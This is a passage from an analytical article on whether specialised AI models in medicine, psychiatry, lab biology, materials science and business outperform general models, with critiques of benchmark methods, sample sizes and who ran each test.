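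Feng and colleagues also used the three general models as judges. The models mostly ranked OpenEvidence best, as the doctors did, but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the doctors' (−0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement). This makes OpenAI's use of GPT-5.5 to grade LifeSciBench look riskier, even with detailed rubrics.

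### MedGemma against larger models

Google makes a more modest claim for MedGemma. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma's developers report that it beats much larger general models on some medical-image tasks while using far less computation. The most compute-intensive model in their comparison took about 500 times as much computation to run as the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma. They report only small losses on general benchmarks compared with Gemma 3, the base model.

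*PsychiatryBench* broadly supports the claim that a small specialist model can compete, though it tests text, not images. MedGemma averaged 78.5% across a range of psychiatric tasks, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (80.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 (80.4%). It beat nearly all the general models at telling specific disorders apart. It scored 81.7% on management plans and 87.7% on sequences of linked questions, where leading general models reached about 96%.

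MedGemma therefore seems stronger at recalling and classifying medical facts than at working out what to do over several steps. To find out how much of this came from medical training, testers would need to run Gemma 3 on the same tasks, not just compare MedGemma with larger models. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company may still be better off with a slightly weaker model on its own servers.

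*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a proprietary general model, first among the models tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only other proprietary general model in the test, was also in the top three.

### What general models still get wrong in medicine

Specialised models have the most to offer where general models are weak. Two studies from the summer of 2026 help to identify those weaknesses, though neither included a specialised model.

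*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care. All nine models got the same 42.1% of the decisions wrong. The failures were concentrated in decisions where the model first had to work out which treatment guideline applied to the patient. In 3% to 9% of the decisions, a model named the correct next step in its reasoning but gave a different final answer.

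The 42.1% combines results from two sets of questions. The first set had 1,586 questions with correct answers taken from US cancer guidelines, and the models jointly failed on 35.7% of them. The other 419 questions came from published reports of patients with colorectal cancer, and the correct answer was whatever the patient's doctors had done. The models jointly failed on 66.4% of these. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so a model that recommended the standard treatment could be marked wrong even if most specialists would agree with it. The 35.7% is therefore a better measure of gaps in the models' knowledge.

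GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other seven models, without scoring higher overall. A typical unsafe commitment would be recommending a treatment when the guideline requires another test first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that systems should pass such decisions to a human and that more training data is unlikely to solve the problem. However, they did not train a model on the guidelines, so they cannot rule out that specialisation would help.

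Ismail and colleagues looked for the same kind of weakness in much more detail, using five difficult cases and 184 grading criteria. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the critical ones. In one case, a patient was admitted with heart failure, which suggested continuing fluid overload. The patient's improving test results were evidence against this, but all three models kept to the original diagnosis.

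All three models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria, but 33 of those 55 came from a single case about pregnancy. Without that case, all three missed 22 of 70, or 31%. The test also had only 10 trivial criteria, so the difference between trivial and critical criteria is less certain than it appears from the percentages.

The study found some evidence that automatic grading is reliable. When language models checked each criterion separately, they agreed with the clinicians 92.8% to 94.6% of the time, compared with about 62% for a grader that marked every criterion as missed. The agreement may be slightly inflated, because clinicians reconsidered their marks wherever at least two of the three models disagreed with them.

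### From the benchmark to the laboratory bench

The GPT-Rosalind scores given earlier are OpenAI's own. The plan for academic laboratories opened for applications only on 15 October, so these laboratories have had little time to run and publish comparisons.

Good scores on biology tests may not lead to better results in the laboratory. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without general AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without.

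These percentages match 4 successes among 77 people with AI and 5 among 76 without it. With so few successes, AI's true effect on the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of about 9 percentage points to a rise of 6. The result is strong evidence against a very large benefit from the models tested, but those models could still have nearly doubled the success rate. It is also weak evidence about GPT-Rosalind or GPT-6 Astra, which are much newer.

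A model could do well on a test like TroubleshootingBench and still be of little help to a novice, for several reasons. The test questions describe what went wrong, whereas a novice has to notice the problem, recognise that it matters and describe it accurately. The model can't correct someone's handling of a pipette. A novice may also be unable to tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

Laboratory work also has many steps, and one failure can ruin the whole experiment. Suppose a task has five steps and a novice succeeds at each 55% of the time. They would complete the task about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). If a model raised the success rate at one step to 70%, a large gain on a benchmark of that step, the completion rate would rise only to about 6.4%. If it raised the success rate to 70% at all five steps, the completion rate would rise to about 17%.

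Experienced scientists may benefit more, because they already have the practical skills and can recognise a poor answer. OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind to these scientists, but the trial did not test whether they benefit more.

### A disputed discovery

When a model is credited with a discovery, it can be hard to separate its contribution from that of the people using it. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

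Both accounts could be true, because helping with a discovery is a weaker claim than making one alone. Who deserves the credit depends on what Claude had received before it suggested the important idea. Claude may have done little more than put the answer into words if the group's unpublished results already pointed to it, but its contribution could be substantial if they described only a puzzle. The dated conversations would help to settle this. The problem resembles benchmark contamination, except that the answer may have reached the model through a user's messages instead of its training data.

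### A small materials model

The clearest result in favour of further training comes from materials science. Chen and colleagues used FrontierMat, a set of 330 research problems, to compare the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a version they had specialised. The original model is fairly small and uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights at a time. To specialise it, they trained it on about 11 billion tokens, mostly from research papers on materials, and then on 133,000 examples of instructions and answers.

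| Model | FrontierMat score |
|---|---|
| Specialised Qwen3.5 | 55.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5 before specialisation | 36.7% |

The small model scored 18.7 points higher than its base, which is a large gain. Its 1.7-point lead over Astra is small relative to the uncertainty in Astra's score, which has a confidence interval from 48.9% to 58.4%. It is reasonable to conclude that the small model performed about as well as the best general model on these problems.

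The specialised model also scored higher than the base model on two of three materials benchmarks written by other researchers, by 8.6 and 14.0 points. On the third, the base model already scored 94.8%, leaving little room for improvement. The average over six general benchmarks rose from 79.0% to 79.8%, although one score fell by 2.3 points. These results make it unlikely that the training only taught the model to do well on FrontierMat.

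Some of the gain may come from a change in how the model answers. Most FrontierMat problems have several correct options. Choosing only some of them earns half credit, but including any wrong option earns none. Four of the five general models selected every correct option plus a wrong one on 35% to 49% of these problems. Astra did so on 19% and the specialised model on 5%. A model that started leaving out doubtful options would score higher under this rule even if its knowledge of materials had not improved.

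Chen and colleagues also tried their training method on a much smaller model. Its score rose by 23.5 points on their own held-out problems but by only 2.5 points on FrontierMat. A specialised model can therefore improve much more on questions like those it was trained on than on new research problems.

### Security and business

Exploits are easier to grade than medical advice, but OpenAI limits outside testing by giving its cyber models only to vetted defenders. The figures given earlier for GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber come from OpenAI's own tests. The AI Security Institute has published results showing that Claude Mythos Preview and the general Astra models can carry out difficult attacks, but those results do not compare a cyber model with the model it was built on.

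*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on 413 business tasks in finance, marketing, product development and general management. Claude Fable 5 did best, solving 56.9%, while human experts solved 92.4% of a separate sample of 33. The researchers work for an AI company, Sovrano AI. They asked the experts who wrote the tasks to revise each task or its grading checklist until a weaker Claude model met no more than 60% of the requirements. This probably makes the gap between humans and models look larger than it is in ordinary work. The gap leaves room for a specialised business model to improve on general ones, but the study did not test any.

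### How long does a specialist's advantage last?

The table compares the specialised products that outsiders or, in materials science, the model's own developers tested against general models.

| Field | Specialised product | Result against general models | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on urgency | ChatGPT Health | About level, from data in Fraile Navarro and colleagues | One answer per case |
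| Doctors' questions | OpenEvidence, UpToDate | Behind, in Vishwanath and colleagues | Few graders, from one institution |
| Doctors' questions | OpenEvidence | Ahead, in Feng and colleagues | The company ran the survey |
| Psychiatry | MedGemma | Close to some much larger models, in *PsychiatryBench* | Does not isolate the effect of medical training |
| Materials science | Specialised Qwen3.5 | Level with the best, in Chen and colleagues | Same researchers built the test and the model |
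| Law (2024) | LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools | Ahead of GPT-4 | Old products and models |

None of these studies followed one specialised product through several generations of general models, so they provide little direct evidence of how long an advantage lasts. The closest case is OpenEvidence, which lost to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then beat the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Because the studies used different methods, these results can't establish a trend. OpenEvidence also updates its product without version numbers, so researchers cannot tell how much it had changed between studies.

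The results are consistent with some advantages lasting longer than others. An advantage in subject knowledge is probably the easiest to lose, because the next general model may have learned the same material. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 lost its lead within five months to a version with a general model's weights. Chen and colleagues' model drew level with Astra in October, so it has not yet been compared with a new generation. Low running costs, the ability to run on a hospital's own computers, and answers designed around doctors' needs may last longer as advantages, because a more capable general model does not automatically provide them.
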